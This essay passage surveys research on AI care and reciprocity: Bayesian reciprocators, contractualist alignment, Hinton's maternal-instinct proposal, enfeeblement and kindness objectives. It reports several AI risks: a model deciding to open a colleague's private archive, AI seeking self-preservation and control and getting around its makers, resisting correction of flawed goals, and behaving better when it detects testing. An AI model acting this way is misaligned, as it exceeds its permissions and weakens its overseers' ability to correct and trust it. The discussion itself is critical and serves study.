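If Alice keeps rather than gives without provocation, Bob's confidence that she is a reciprocator falls to 17% and he stops giving to her. If she keeps after he has kept, his confidence rises to 64%, because a reciprocator would not give to someone who had just behaved selfishly. Simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, don't involve this inference about motives.

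To make it, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having players reason from what they have both seen and know they have both seen. Alice and Bob can then share one set of beliefs about their history, the same beliefs an outsider would form by watching it with them.

Bob's behaviour in the last row of the table is less attractive. Alice has given to him even though he gave her nothing, so he concludes that she is probably an altruist. His B is now below one third, and he keeps. Once a Bayesian Reciprocator identifies an unconditional altruist, it will accept her gifts and give nothing back unless it gains by giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only the welfare of those it recognises as its own type.

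The Bayesian Reciprocator was tested in evolutionary simulations. Players in a population of ten met in randomly generated games with varying costs, benefits and numbers of options. Occasionally a player switched type, either at random or by copying another player, usually a successful one. Selfish players dominated when pairs met only once or twice, but the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type when they met three or more times. In nine-round games, it beat the selfish players as long as players acted in error less than 30% of the time. It often identified a selfish partner within a few rounds, but took longer to recognise an altruist because altruists and reciprocators both begin by giving.

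The agent also learned by watching games it wasn't in. In another set of simulations, no pair ever met twice, but players could observe how others behaved. Selfish players won when observation was rare. When it was common, reciprocators won, because a player who cheated one person lost the help of others. Reciprocators could tolerate a small rate of misperception when everyone could see every game, but selfish players took over once that rate reached 7.5%.

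Finally, the agent played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's opponents included tit-for-tat, more forgiving versions of it, and strategies designed for extortion. The established cooperative strategies broke down when more than about 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still came out ahead at two or three times that rate. It treats one bad move by a trusted partner as probably an accident. At very high error rates or in very short games, however, players who always defected won.

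These players were all programs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that similar inferences could help AI systems cooperate with people, but they did not test the agent with people. They also argue that nobody can imitate the agent's behaviour without adopting it, and that a false cooperator would reveal itself by defecting a few times. That is plausible in a long series of small games. But the agent can consider only the types of player it starts with, and in the basic contest none of these cooperates for years and then defects once, when the stakes are high enough. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave agents that discover new types to future work.

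### What everyone could agree to

Suppose an assistant trusts both the man and his daughter completely. She wants it to tell her whenever he misses a dose, and he would prefer it to tell her nothing. A Bayesian Reciprocator would add up their payoffs under each option and choose the option with the larger total. Contractualism, a family of views in moral and political philosophy, is instead based on what the people affected could agree to.

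Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply this idea to AI. They describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties enter freely, without deception or coercion, because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. That alternative is the disagreement point, meaning what each party to a bargain is left with if no agreement is reached. To measure how good an agreement is, they borrow a formula from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together everybody's gains over the disagreement point:

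mutual benefit of x = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is what person i gains from arrangement x. In this example, the man and his daughter could gain the following amounts compared with having no assistant.

| What the assistant tells her | His gain | Her gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every missed dose | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Only three misses in a row | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
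| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Adding their gains favours telling her everything, even though that leaves him barely better off than with no assistant. Multiplying the gains favours the compromise, because a small gain for either person pulls the product down.

The result also depends on what each of them could do without the other's agreement. If a neighbour who saw her father every day could give the daughter 5 units of reassurance, her gains from the first two options would fall to 7 and 1. The products of the two parties' gains would then be 7 and 6, so the result would shift in her favour, to telling her everything, because she needs the agreement less.

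Getting everyone together to bargain takes time, and even working out what they would agree to can require a lot of information. Levine and colleagues therefore want AI systems to approximate the agreement by cheaper methods and save the expensive ones for cases that need them. They call this resource-rational contractualism. The system chooses a method m, which leads it to an arrangement xₘ, so as to maximise

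expected value of [mutual benefit of xₘ − cost of using m on xₘ]

Negotiation among the people affected, as in a citizens' assembly, takes the most effort. It takes less effort for a system to simulate the negotiation, which Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining, or to imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way. The easiest method is to follow an existing rule, assuming that it records what people would have agreed to in ordinary cases.

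A system that treats rules as stored agreements has a way to identify exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, a town forbids noise after 10 pm, but everyone in earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and is happy for it to continue. A police officer unaware of this would reasonably enforce the rule, but a system with this information could infer that enforcement would protect nobody.

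To test whether language models could reason in this way, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 stories about AI agents tempted to break a rule. In the easy half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit. In the hard half, it would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. They gave the stories to DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and told the models to follow rules, to simulate a bargain, or to choose whichever method suited the case. In a fourth condition, the models only had to answer yes or no.

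Following rules took little computation and worked well on the easy stories but badly on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost perfect on both but used the most text. Models that could choose their method used more text than rule-following but less than bargaining, and their accuracy stayed high. The smallest of the four models, o4-mini, seemed to gain most from the guidance.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with answers that Levine and colleagues chose. They counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard story because it produced mutual benefit, and in the bargaining prompt they told the models to look for mutual benefit and treat the result as the moral answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply a contractualist standard when told to, and with less computation when they choose their method, but it isn't evidence that the standard is right.

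One of the stories gives reason for doubt. An AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague nobody can reach. It knows the rule against searching private archives, but the email would save a project that a $1.2 million bonus pool and Chloe's job security depend on. When asked for only a yes or no, DeepSeek R1 said no, which counted as a mistake. When it simulated a bargain, it decided that Chloe would consent and said yes.

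Perhaps she would, but the prompt also told the model to assume that its decision need not set a precedent, and in practice it would set one. If every assistant could open private folders whenever it imagined the owner would consent, the rule would protect people only when the assistant imagined a refusal. Asking what would happen if everyone acted this way, which is another of Levine and colleagues' methods, might well have favoured the answer they marked as wrong.

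### What reciprocity has in its favour

An unconditional helper is easy to take advantage of. In the simulations, an altruist kept giving to selfish players at a loss to itself, even though they would never give it anything. This matters more for an AI agent spending someone else's money than for a household robot with few needs of its own. If the man's assistant negotiates with a pharmacy's software and gives the pharmacy's profits the same weight as his savings, a pharmacy that cares only about profit will do very well at his expense. An assistant that was generous only to fair dealers would protect him and give the pharmacy a reason to deal fairly.

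Altruism alone does not always protect third parties either. An altruist that could foresee all the consequences would refuse to help a swindler, because it would count the victim's losses. Usually it can't, so how someone has treated others is useful evidence of what they will do with help.

Contractualism also offers a way to settle conflicts between people, which don't arise in an assistance game with one person. A system that serves many people needs a way to decide between them, and an instruction to care about them all doesn't specify how much one person may lose for another's benefit. Levine and colleagues argue that a fair process of agreement avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the rest. The parties have to find terms that each can accept, but they don't have to share a conception of the good life.

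Negotiation also gives a refusal more weight. In the off-switch game, the man's refusal counted only as evidence, but an agreement with him can't be made without his consent. This advantage shrinks when the system simulates the negotiation, because the outcome then depends on its prediction of whether he would refuse.

### When people expect nothing back

Even among people, only some relationships depend on returning favours. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) distinguish four functions that a relationship can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each relationship combines these functions differently, and the norms can differ for the two people in it. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round.

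Earp and colleagues think that the right behaviour for an AI system depends on its role. They imagine a lonely, depressed user who turns to a chatbot, which replies that it can't discuss personal matters. This might be a sensible boundary for a mathematics tutor, but it would be a serious failure for a mental health screener. On this view, no single rule of reciprocity would suit every AI system, just as none would suit both shopkeepers and nurses.

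Human norms may not fully apply to AI systems. A friend who cooked last night might fairly expect a rest tonight. Earp and colleagues point out that AI systems do not get tired and probably lack conscious experience, which removes some of the usual reasons for taking turns. The company that provides a chatbot also shapes what it does, so a user may experience the relationship as care while the company treats it as a transaction.

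Chen and Saxe (2026), in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, tested what people expect after one person does another a favour. If a man buys his colleague coffee, she might pay next time (reciprocity), or he might pay again (precedent). Across six online experiments with 599 American adults, people expected reciprocity over precedent only between equals.

In the first experiment, participants read 18 everyday stories and rated what would happen next on a scale from 1 to 7. When the two characters had equal power, status or influence, reciprocity scored 4.75 and precedent 4.49. When one had more than the other, precedent scored 5.25 and reciprocity 3.48. When the stories gave no information about the relationship, the two scores did not clearly differ. In a second experiment, the direction of the inequality didn't matter. Participants expected both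 generous bosses and generous subordinates to go on being generous.

The pattern also held when money was at stake. Participants played pairs of games with simulated partners whom Chen and Saxe described as higher, lower or equal in rank. In the last experiment, receiving a favour earned two points and doing one earned one point, but both players got nothing if they chose the same role. After a successful first round with someone of a different rank, participants tended to keep their roles, even if that meant giving again and earning less. They were more willing to swap roles with equals, although this risked leaving both players with nothing.

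A Bayesian Reciprocator could easily misjudge such relationships. If an uncle always pays for lunch, his nephew looks selfish to an agent that can classify people only as reciprocators, altruists or egoists. But the nephew may be doing what everyone in the family expects. The agent would need to know the norm as well as the payoffs to interpret his behaviour correctly.

Most people and their AI assistants are hardly equals, so people may well expect an assistant that helped yesterday to help again today, without thinking they owe it anything. However, Chen and Saxe studied only expectations about other people, and only in the United States. Their stories didn't cover very close relationships, such as between parent and infant. A precedent also doesn't reveal the giver's motive. An employee who brings the boss coffee every morning may be fond of her or want a promotion.

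### People with nothing to offer

The philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasts two views of who has claims of justice in his 1990 article *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*. On the first, justice as reciprocity, people have such claims only if they can contribute to a shared system of cooperation. The self-interested version of this view bases claims on the power to benefit or harm others, which recalls David Hume's remarks about creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. A fairer version gives every contributor a decent share, however weak their bargaining position, but still excludes people who cannot contribute. On the subject-centred view, a person's claims rest on facts about that person, such as their needs, whether or not they can do anything for others.

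A newborn has claims of justice under the subject-centred view, but has them under justice as reciprocity only if future contributions count. Someone who holds the reciprocity view can still think it cruel to neglect a person who will never contribute, but can't consider it an injustice to that person.

Buchanan also argued that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how others organise cooperation. A woman who uses a wheelchair, for example, may be able to work in an office only if it has a lift. If only contributors have claims, she has no claim to the lift she needs in order to contribute.

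Like the noisy-choice method, the Bayesian Reciprocator must rely on its starting assumptions about someone who never has a chance to act. With its usual starting value of 50%, it would give an infant's payoff half the weight of its own. If the designers had chosen zero, it would give the infant's payoff no weight. If it wrongly treated the infant as having chosen not to give, it would soon infer that the infant was selfish.

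Contractualists can reply by appealing to hypothetical agreements. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Someone who might turn out to be disabled has a reason to provide for disabled people, although Rawls simplified the problem by assuming that everyone could cooperate over a full life. T. M. Scanlon, who asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject, considered letting trustees object on behalf of beings that cannot assess principles for themselves. Neither version requires the person who benefits to have bargaining power.

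Levine and colleagues also rely on hypothetical agreement, since they prompt models to treat absent people as present. They include everyone a decision might affect, whether or not those people can contribute. In effect, they accept the subject-centred view of who should be included and then use mutual benefit to settle the terms. They could not have used Nash's formula to decide whom to include, because it multiplies the gains of whichever people the designers have chosen.

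Hypothetical agreement is easier to defend for Chloe than for an infant, because her interests are known, she has a record of past decisions, and she can complain when she gets back. An infant's trustee has to judge what is good for the child and argue for it, while the child can neither confirm that judgment nor pay for the service. The trustee's duty to the child is one-sided, even if everyone else involved is bargaining.

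## The case for one-sided care

People who think AI should care about us without expecting anything back take the care of infants as their model, though infants are a hard case for anyone who bases justice on reciprocity.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas used parents' duty to their children as the model for responsibility in general. He observed that duties are usually reciprocal, but that everyone already accepted this one as an exception. A newborn can't promise anything, but in Jonas's view its mere existence obliges the people around it to look after it. He argued that people alive now have a similar responsibility for future generations, who can't do anything for them in return.

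Emmanuel Levinas extended the idea to every encounter between people. He held that each of us is responsible for the other person even if they take no responsibility for us, and that whether they do is up to them.

Jonas's example is persuasive partly because a newborn, unlike the man who has stopped taking his tablets, has no plans for a carer to override. Anyone who wants an AI system to give the man one-sided care has to explain what caring for an adult has in common with caring for a baby.

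### How care differs from exchange and command

*How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele and colleagues, 2025) sorts relationships by how the people in them combine their goals, abilities and resources.

| Relationship | How it works | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Each side trades what it has for what it needs | Neighbours take turns driving to hospital |
| Dominance | The weaker side puts the stronger side's goals first | An employee cancels a holiday to meet the boss's deadline |
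| Communal | Both sides pool what they have for shared goals | A couple save for a house in one account |
| Care | The stronger side uses its resources for the weaker side's goals or interests | A father gets up at night for his baby |

Dominance and care both begin with one side having more power, but they have opposite results. In care, the stronger side helps because the weaker side lacks resources, and it often aims to make the weaker side more capable.

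By this test, an obedient machine could be either a servant or a carer. If an assistant follows the man's instructions because he can switch it off, he dominates it. If it became far more capable than he is and still worked for his goals, it would be caring for him.

Thomas and colleagues propose that people grasp the difference between care and trade before they can talk. Researchers can infer what infants expect because infants look longer at events that surprise them. In some of these studies, infants expected large and small characters in a close relationship to respond differently to each other's distress. This suggests that care is a basic idea for people, rather than one they first understand as an unusually generous trade. However, infants' expectations are weak evidence of what anyone owes.

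Gopnik argues that the main moral theories have trouble with care. A utilitarian adds up harms and benefits, but parents who devote years to a dying child may lose more than the child gains, and most people still admire them. A Kantian looks for rules that bind everyone equally, but people feel obliged to look after their own relatives in a way they don't for strangers with the same needs. A social contract assumes independent parties who trade interchangeable goods, but underpaid nursing-home workers often said they kept going during the pandemic because they couldn't abandon a particular resident. A home nurse Gopnik knows bought her patients' groceries and set rat traps in their rooms, although no insurer would pay her to.

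Gopnik also argues that caring is more than adding another person's goals to one's own. In her account, a carer recognises that her goals conflict with the other person's and still helps them get what they need to pursue theirs. Suppose the daughter whose utility includes a share of her father's welfare is convinced that he should stay indoors while he recovers from an illness, but he wants to go fishing. If she maximises that utility, with his welfare as she judges it, she keeps him at home, whereas a carer in Gopnik's sense might well drive him to the lake.

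Thomas and colleagues write that a carer usually pursues what she believes is in the other person's best interest, often because that person cannot achieve it or doesn't know what it is. But carers may put autonomy first with elderly parents, friends and people they mentor, and help them with goals that the carers consider unwise. Even parents of infants face a similar choice when they decide whether to let a baby cry itself to sleep.

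### Alignment methods and the caring relationship

Gopnik has suggested that alignment researchers should learn from parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. The writer Brian Christian (2025) argues in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* that alignment methods have already been moving towards care. He reviews the successive ways people have told machines what to do and asks what relationship each implies.

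Programmers began by writing out the machine's behaviour in code. With reward functions, they became more like managers who set incentives for a subordinate. Parents use incentives too, and theirs can also backfire. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began forcing him to drink water so she could earn more. But the carer sets the rewards in a family, while in reinforcement learning the person who wants help has to set them correctly.

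Inverse reinforcement learning made the relationship between person and machine more like that of teacher and apprentice. Christian compares a machine adopting a person's goal to a carer taking on the goals of someone less capable. Children do something similar at 18 months, when they will pick up an object that an adult is struggling to reach or open a door for someone whose hands are full.

RLHF came next. Researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person which of two clips looked more like a backflip, a few hundred times over about an hour. Christian says the chatbots built with this method give the answer a focus group would most approve of. He calls this a democratic notion of care, "for better or worse".

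That last step looks less like progress towards care than the one before it, because an apprentice attends to the person in front of it, while a chatbot trained on strangers' judgments has learned what pleases people in general. Christian's history also describes the relationship each method implies, not what motivates the resulting system. He accepts that adopting a person's goals falls short of care, because people with limited movement can't demonstrate much, good carers help in ways nobody asked for, and carers sometimes have to refuse.

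### Grounds for refusing a request

A system that learns only from a compulsive gambler's behaviour would help him gamble. Christian lists four grounds on which a carer might refuse what someone wants. These might apply if the gambler asked his assistant to cancel his prescription.

- **The carer has preferences of its own.** A parent's wish that a child should not be electrocuted outweighs the child's wish to push something metal into a socket. Chatbots similarly refuse to help with bombs and fraud because other people object, whether those people are the state, the company or the raters. The assistant might refuse the man because its maker fears a lawsuit.
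- **The person's future self would object.** A child may one day be grateful for limits on sweets and screen time. The assistant might refuse because the man would regret his decision in ten years.
- **The person's goals conflict, and some are higher than others.** If the man wants a clear head but also wants to see his granddaughter grow up, the assistant might side with the second goal.
- **Some things are good for people whatever they want.** Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking, so people can crave what they don't enjoy. The assistant might refuse because health is good for the man, full stop.

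Christian offers these as candidates and does not choose between them. The carer's own preferences can justify refusing to help someone hurt others, but they are a poor reason to overrule an adult about his own body. Appeals to his future self or his higher goals sound more respectful because they rely on his own judgment. But he can't confirm today what he will think in ten years, and his later gratitude may result from the refusal itself. The appeal to objective well-being avoids that problem by relying on a theory of what is good for people, but he may reject that theory.

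All four grounds are easier to accept for a child, who will eventually have more say. Jonas thought that a parent's responsibility ends naturally when the child can take responsibility in turn.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known proposal for one-sided care in AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he called for developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI. According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton argued that any smart AI that pursues goals will soon want to stay alive and gain more control, because both help it achieve its other goals. Developers hope to keep such systems submissive, but he thinks a much smarter system would get around them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Safety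 will then depend on what the system wants. The only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

A baby has only narrow control over its mother. Its crying gets her out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and when it sees a doctor. Crying alerts her that something is wrong, and when it stops she can tell that she has fixed the problem, but it affects her only because she already cares. Hinton is therefore describing influence that depends on the stronger party's goodwill. If he is right that people will be unable to restrain such AI systems by force, that may be the only influence people have left.

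He also argues that this goodwill would last. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he considered an AI that could rewrite its own code. A mother whose baby is crying may want to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would likewise have a reason to keep caring.

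The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an agent deciding whether to change its goals will judge the change by its current goals. But the same reasoning would lead an agent to keep a flawed form of care. A system that valued people's safety but not their freedom would expect a correction to endanger them, so it would resist it. Designers would need to get the system's concern for people right, or at least make it willing to accept changes, before it became too powerful to correct.

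Hinton admitted in Las Vegas that he did not know how to build such instincts. Testing for them would also be hard, because an AI that detects it is being evaluated may behave better than usual. At Starmus, Hinton called this a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of an idea LeCun had long held. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes LeCun's plan, which he calls objective-driven AI. Engineers would design the system so that it could only pursue the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails. These would include empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun sees such rules as the machine equivalent of the instincts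 evolution gave animals.

The two proposals differ more than LeCun's reply suggests. LeCun's system gets its objectives from people, and guardrails limit how it pursues them. In Hinton's proposal, the objective is concern for people. LeCun's version leaves people in charge, which is attractive if engineers can build an architecture that a very intelligent system cannot get around. Hinton expects subservience to fail because such a system would find a way around it.

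LeCun also noted that parental instincts have an encouraging side effect, which is that people and many other animals befriend helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. But this concern is selective. At Starmus, Hinton pointed out that people consider themselves cleverer than chickens and so don't think chickens deserve rights. An AI whose concern for people was only a side effect could exclude them in the same way, so designers would have to deliberately direct its concern at people.

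### Treating adults as children

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN at the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and that nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. The two still disagreed a year later, when they appeared on a panel at Ai4 in August 2026. Li criticised both "doomerism" and utopian talk, and again described AI as a tool that does harm when people use it badly (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

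Li and Hinton disagree largely about what kind of thing AI will be. If it remains a tool, responsibility lies with the people who make and use it, and no one has reason to accept the position of a baby. If it becomes an agent that people can't control, their dignity will depend partly on how it is disposed to treat them. Li's objection still applies in that case, because people can be safe and well fed but have no say in their own lives.

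The parent analogy is weak here because most children catch up with their parents, while Hinton expects machines to move further ahead of people. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton hoped, in a slide at a 2026 conference in Toronto, that AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". A parent who thinks her child's potential is limited may stop preparing the child for independence, and an AI with the same opinion of adults might likewise never hand decisions back to them.

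The best reply is to keep one-sided care but drop the comparison with a baby. Doctors know more about medicine than their patients and have a duty to treat an unconscious patient without expecting anything back. But a competent patient can still refuse treatment, so greater ability doesn't bring greater authority. Thomas and colleagues' examples of elderly parents and friends fit this pattern. So does a description of care in the *Introduction* to the 2025 collection that includes their essay, in which a carer may aim to give people enough resources to reach their own goals, as a richer community might do for a poorer one. An assistant that cared in this way would tell the man what the tablets do, offer to ask about a drug that leaves his head clear, and then accept his answer.

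This reply gives up the feature of motherhood that Hinton relies on most, which is that nobody has to persuade a mother to respond to a crying baby. Respecting an adult's decisions is less instinctive. The carer has to hold back even when she is sure she knows better, and a strong motivation to protect people would make that harder for an AI system. Designers would have to build in restraint as well as concern.

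Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the alignment company Softmax, would avoid the role of parent. He told the 2025 conference that developers should build collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. Collaboration suits adults better, provided the stronger party still has a reason to collaborate.

### Whether care needs a body

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks Hinton's proposal is implausible because maternal care depends on emotions, which depend on a biochemistry that computers lack. In *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) summarises this argument and adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave once its incentives change.

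Gopnik's account of the biology supports part of this. Mammalian mothers face a conflict with their young, because a mother loses the calories that go into her milk. Genetic, neural and hormonal mechanisms evolved that lead her to put the baby's needs first. Her motive can be entirely one-sided, but evolution favoured it because mothers whose young survived left more descendants. An AI has neither the hormones nor that evolutionary history.

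On the other hand, the same biology shows that care doesn't require motherhood. In prairie voles, the chemicals involved in maternal care also underlie fathers' attachment to their mates. Human fathers, grandparents and unrelated adults undergo physical changes like those of mothers when they look after a baby. Gopnik concludes that people come to love others by caring for them, and in a 2025 interview with Early Childhood Matters she denied that caregiving is automatic or instinctual. If she is right, "maternal instinct" is a poor name for what Hinton wants, but his argument depends only on a strong and lasting disposition to look after people, which need not be maternal or instinctive.

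Whether such a disposition could exist without feelings depends on what "care" means. Thagard is probably right that no present machine feels what a mother feels. But in Mohseni's sense, care means what a system reliably does, and that is mostly what the man with the tablets needs from his assistant.

This reply does not resolve Boran's worry about changing incentives. People have seen parents look after children through famine and war, so they have some idea of when human care lasts and when it fails. They have no such record for machines, and a machine that behaves well only under test could produce a misleading one. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a response to Thagard, agrees with him about the missing biochemistry but argues that it is not the whole problem, since a machine's simulated emotions are strategic. This objection is more serious, because a machine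 that displays concern as a strategy can stop displaying it if its strategy changes.

If machines had feelings, one-sided care would raise a different difficulty. In Toronto, Hinton said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves. Boran complains that Hinton's metaphor treats self-sacrifice as natural for women. Designing a being with feelings to put itself last might be worse than expecting it to do so. A defender could say that the AI would be doing what it most wanted, but its makers would have chosen what it wanted, so its willingness would not show that they had treated it fairly. This difficulty does not arise if the AI has no interests to sacrifice.

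Boran also thinks that talk of mothers distracts from accountability. Hinton has said that you can fire an assistant but not your mother, and he presents this as a point in favour of mothers. But firing is one of the ways people hold an assistant to account. Boran's demand for governance is compatible with Hinton's proposal, at least while companies still control what they build, and Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

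### Devotion to some, neglect of others

Gopnik concedes that intense devotion to the people we love can turn into indifference or even hostility towards everyone else. She cites Jo Cutler and colleagues (2021), who found that older adults around the world were more generous and helpful than younger ones but also favoured their own group more.

An assistant devoted to one user could have the same fault. Suppose a clinic has one appointment left tomorrow, which is worth 3 units to the man and 10 to a sicker stranger. The assistant counts the man's welfare in full and multiplies the stranger's by w. It leaves the appointment for the stranger only if

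10w > 3

which means that w must be above 0.3. At w = 0.1, it takes the appointment, and if every assistant did likewise, appointments would go to whoever had the fastest software. At w = 1, it gives up the appointment, and it would give up anything else of the man's that someone needed more. He could hardly rely on it as his.

Religious traditions have tried to widen devotion without weakening it. In one Buddhist practice, people first imagine how they feel towards someone they love, then gradually extend the feeling to strangers and enemies. The Confucian philosopher Mengzi also began with feelings for close family and asked how to extend them to a whole state. Gopnik doubts that telling everybody to love everybody else is a realistic plan for an economy. The idea may be more realistic for software, which can attend to many people at once and doesn't tire.

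Even if the system loved everyone equally, it would still have one appointment and two people who want it. Levinas accepted that responsibility for one person becomes a problem of justice as soon as a third person appears, because the claims of the two others must then be compared. A workable answer is to let the assistant favor its user within impartial rules. If the clinic gives appointments to the sickest patients first, the man's assistant can present his case as well as possible, and the appointment may still go to the stranger. Parents who would do anything for their children likewise send them to schools that mark everyone's exams by the same standard.

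Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He uses "care" to mean the way things come to matter to people, and notes that members of a drug cartel care about their business in this sense. He thinks care is ethical only if it also respects accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and freedom from domination. Reciprocity therefore limits how a carer may treat people, but it is not the carer's motive for helping.

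### Help that weakens people

A carer who does everything for people may leave them unable to do anything for themselves, a danger Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement. In Rousse's summary of Russell's account, people hand over more and more work to machines until they lose the knowledge needed to maintain their own civilisation, and become passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Russell thinks the remedy has to be partly cultural, since people would need to keep valuing autonomy and ability even when they no longer had to.

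Christian finds the same fear in early science fiction. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms, and a machine that supplies everything they need has replaced both their work and their care for one another. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), a house cooks, cleans and ties the children's shoes. When their father proposes to switch it off for a while, the children are appalled that they would have to brush their own teeth.

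Christian concludes that true care must help people to look after each other, and to need less care themselves. The second aim isn't always achievable. A hospice patient won't recover, but a carer may still help the patient prepare for what is coming. The first aim is easy to overlook in a household with a capable AI assistant. If the assistant books a man's appointments, drives him to the clinic and keeps him company afterwards, his daughter has fewer reasons to visit. Each task helps him, but together they may leave him with fewer of her visits, which he valued more than the help.

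Rousse argues that lost knowledge is only part of the danger, because people could also lose the ability to care about things. He breaks this ability into four skills that need practice:

- noticing that something matters before having worked out why;
- putting a vague concern into words that others can act on;
- committing to a person or project without any guarantee of success;
- making requests and promises, and repairing the damage when they fail.

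He thinks dating apps that arrange people into a menu of options weaken the first of these, and software that drafts our messages and arguments weakens the second. He contrasts caring with catering, which means giving people what they ask for straight away. A caring assistant might help the man find words for what bothers him about the tablets, while a catering one would send his doctor a polished complaint.

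This is a philosophical argument, and Rousse reports no measurements of people losing these skills. Related evidence shows that toddlers whose carers keep taking over their play tend to have smaller vocabularies and more difficulty with numbers, although carers may also step in more when a child is already struggling. This is weak evidence about adults, who give up many skills, such as washing clothes by hand, without harming their ability to care.

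A defender of one-sided care can reply that a carer who makes people less capable has failed by the standards of care. Gopnik holds, as do Thomas and colleagues, that carers often aim to make people more capable. This answers the objection to the ideal, but a machine might fall short of that ideal more easily than a person would. Parents teach children to tie their shoes partly because they are tired of doing it for them. An assistant that never tires lacks this reason to stop doing things for people, so its designers would have to make it care about people's abilities.

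In Bradbury's story, the father wants his son to learn to paint, so he removes a machine that paints pictures. A parent may do this for a child. But if an assistant stopped booking the man's appointments so that he would stay in practice, it would be withholding help from an adult for his own good. Unless he had agreed to this, he could object much as he would to finding the tablet in his porridge.

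## Ways to build one-sided concern into a system

Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into a machine, but researchers have proposed several ways to train a system to help others without getting anything back. One rewards the system when it predicts that other people will do well. Others reward it for widening people's options, train it to represent other people much as it represents itself, or train it to follow written principles. Most experiments so far have taken place in very simple worlds, often with simulated people.

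### Counting other people's rewards

The most direct method is to make other people's rewards the system's own goal. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, defines kindness as an intrinsic motivation to maximise the reward functions of everyone the system knows. With a mislabelled index corrected, his objective is to choose the action that maximises

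Σⱼ E[ Rⱼ(aⱼ at time t) + γRⱼ(aⱼ at t + 1) + γ²Rⱼ(aⱼ at t + 2) + … ]

The sum runs over every known person j. Rⱼ is that person's reward function, aⱼ is what they do at each moment, E is the expected value and γ gives later rewards less weight. The formula resembles the Bayesian Reciprocator's, but without the condition that others cooperate, so someone who has never helped the system counts as much as someone who helps it every day.

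Hewson describes how to train a language model on this objective. Suppose the man writes that he is sick of his tablets, and the model drafts a reply. The model then swaps the names on the messages, reads the conversation as if it were the man, and predicts what he would say next. Training makes the model more or less likely to write such a reply, depending on the reward it estimates he would receive. Hewson divides the network into a part that acts and learns from rewards, and a part that predicts and learns only from its prediction errors. He hopes this will stop the model from skewing its predictions to earn more reward.

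The man's reward is hard to estimate. Hewson assumes that other people's reward functions resemble the model's own, and proposes using the model's to infer theirs. But a model has never felt dizzy, and if its training has rewarded sensible health advice, it may estimate that the man finds another reminder rewarding. His real replies would correct its predictions of what he says, but they wouldn't directly correct its estimate of how much he values the reminder.

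Hewson also counts only the rewards people receive during the conversation, to keep the problem manageable. A soothing reply could therefore score higher than an unwelcome warning, because any harm from missed tablets comes after the conversation ends.

Hewson ran no experiments. He acknowledges that developers could not apply the method to existing large models without changing their architecture, and that a model with its own idea of kindness would follow instructions less closely and so need new guardrails. He also leaves open how to infer other people's reward functions, which is the part that matters most if their goals differ from the model's.

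### Widening people's options

A robot that clears a blocked corridor helps the person behind it, whether they are going to the kitchen or the front door. The robot doesn't need to know which. Some researchers therefore reward assistants for increasing people's empowerment, a measure of how much a person can influence what happens next. As Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it,

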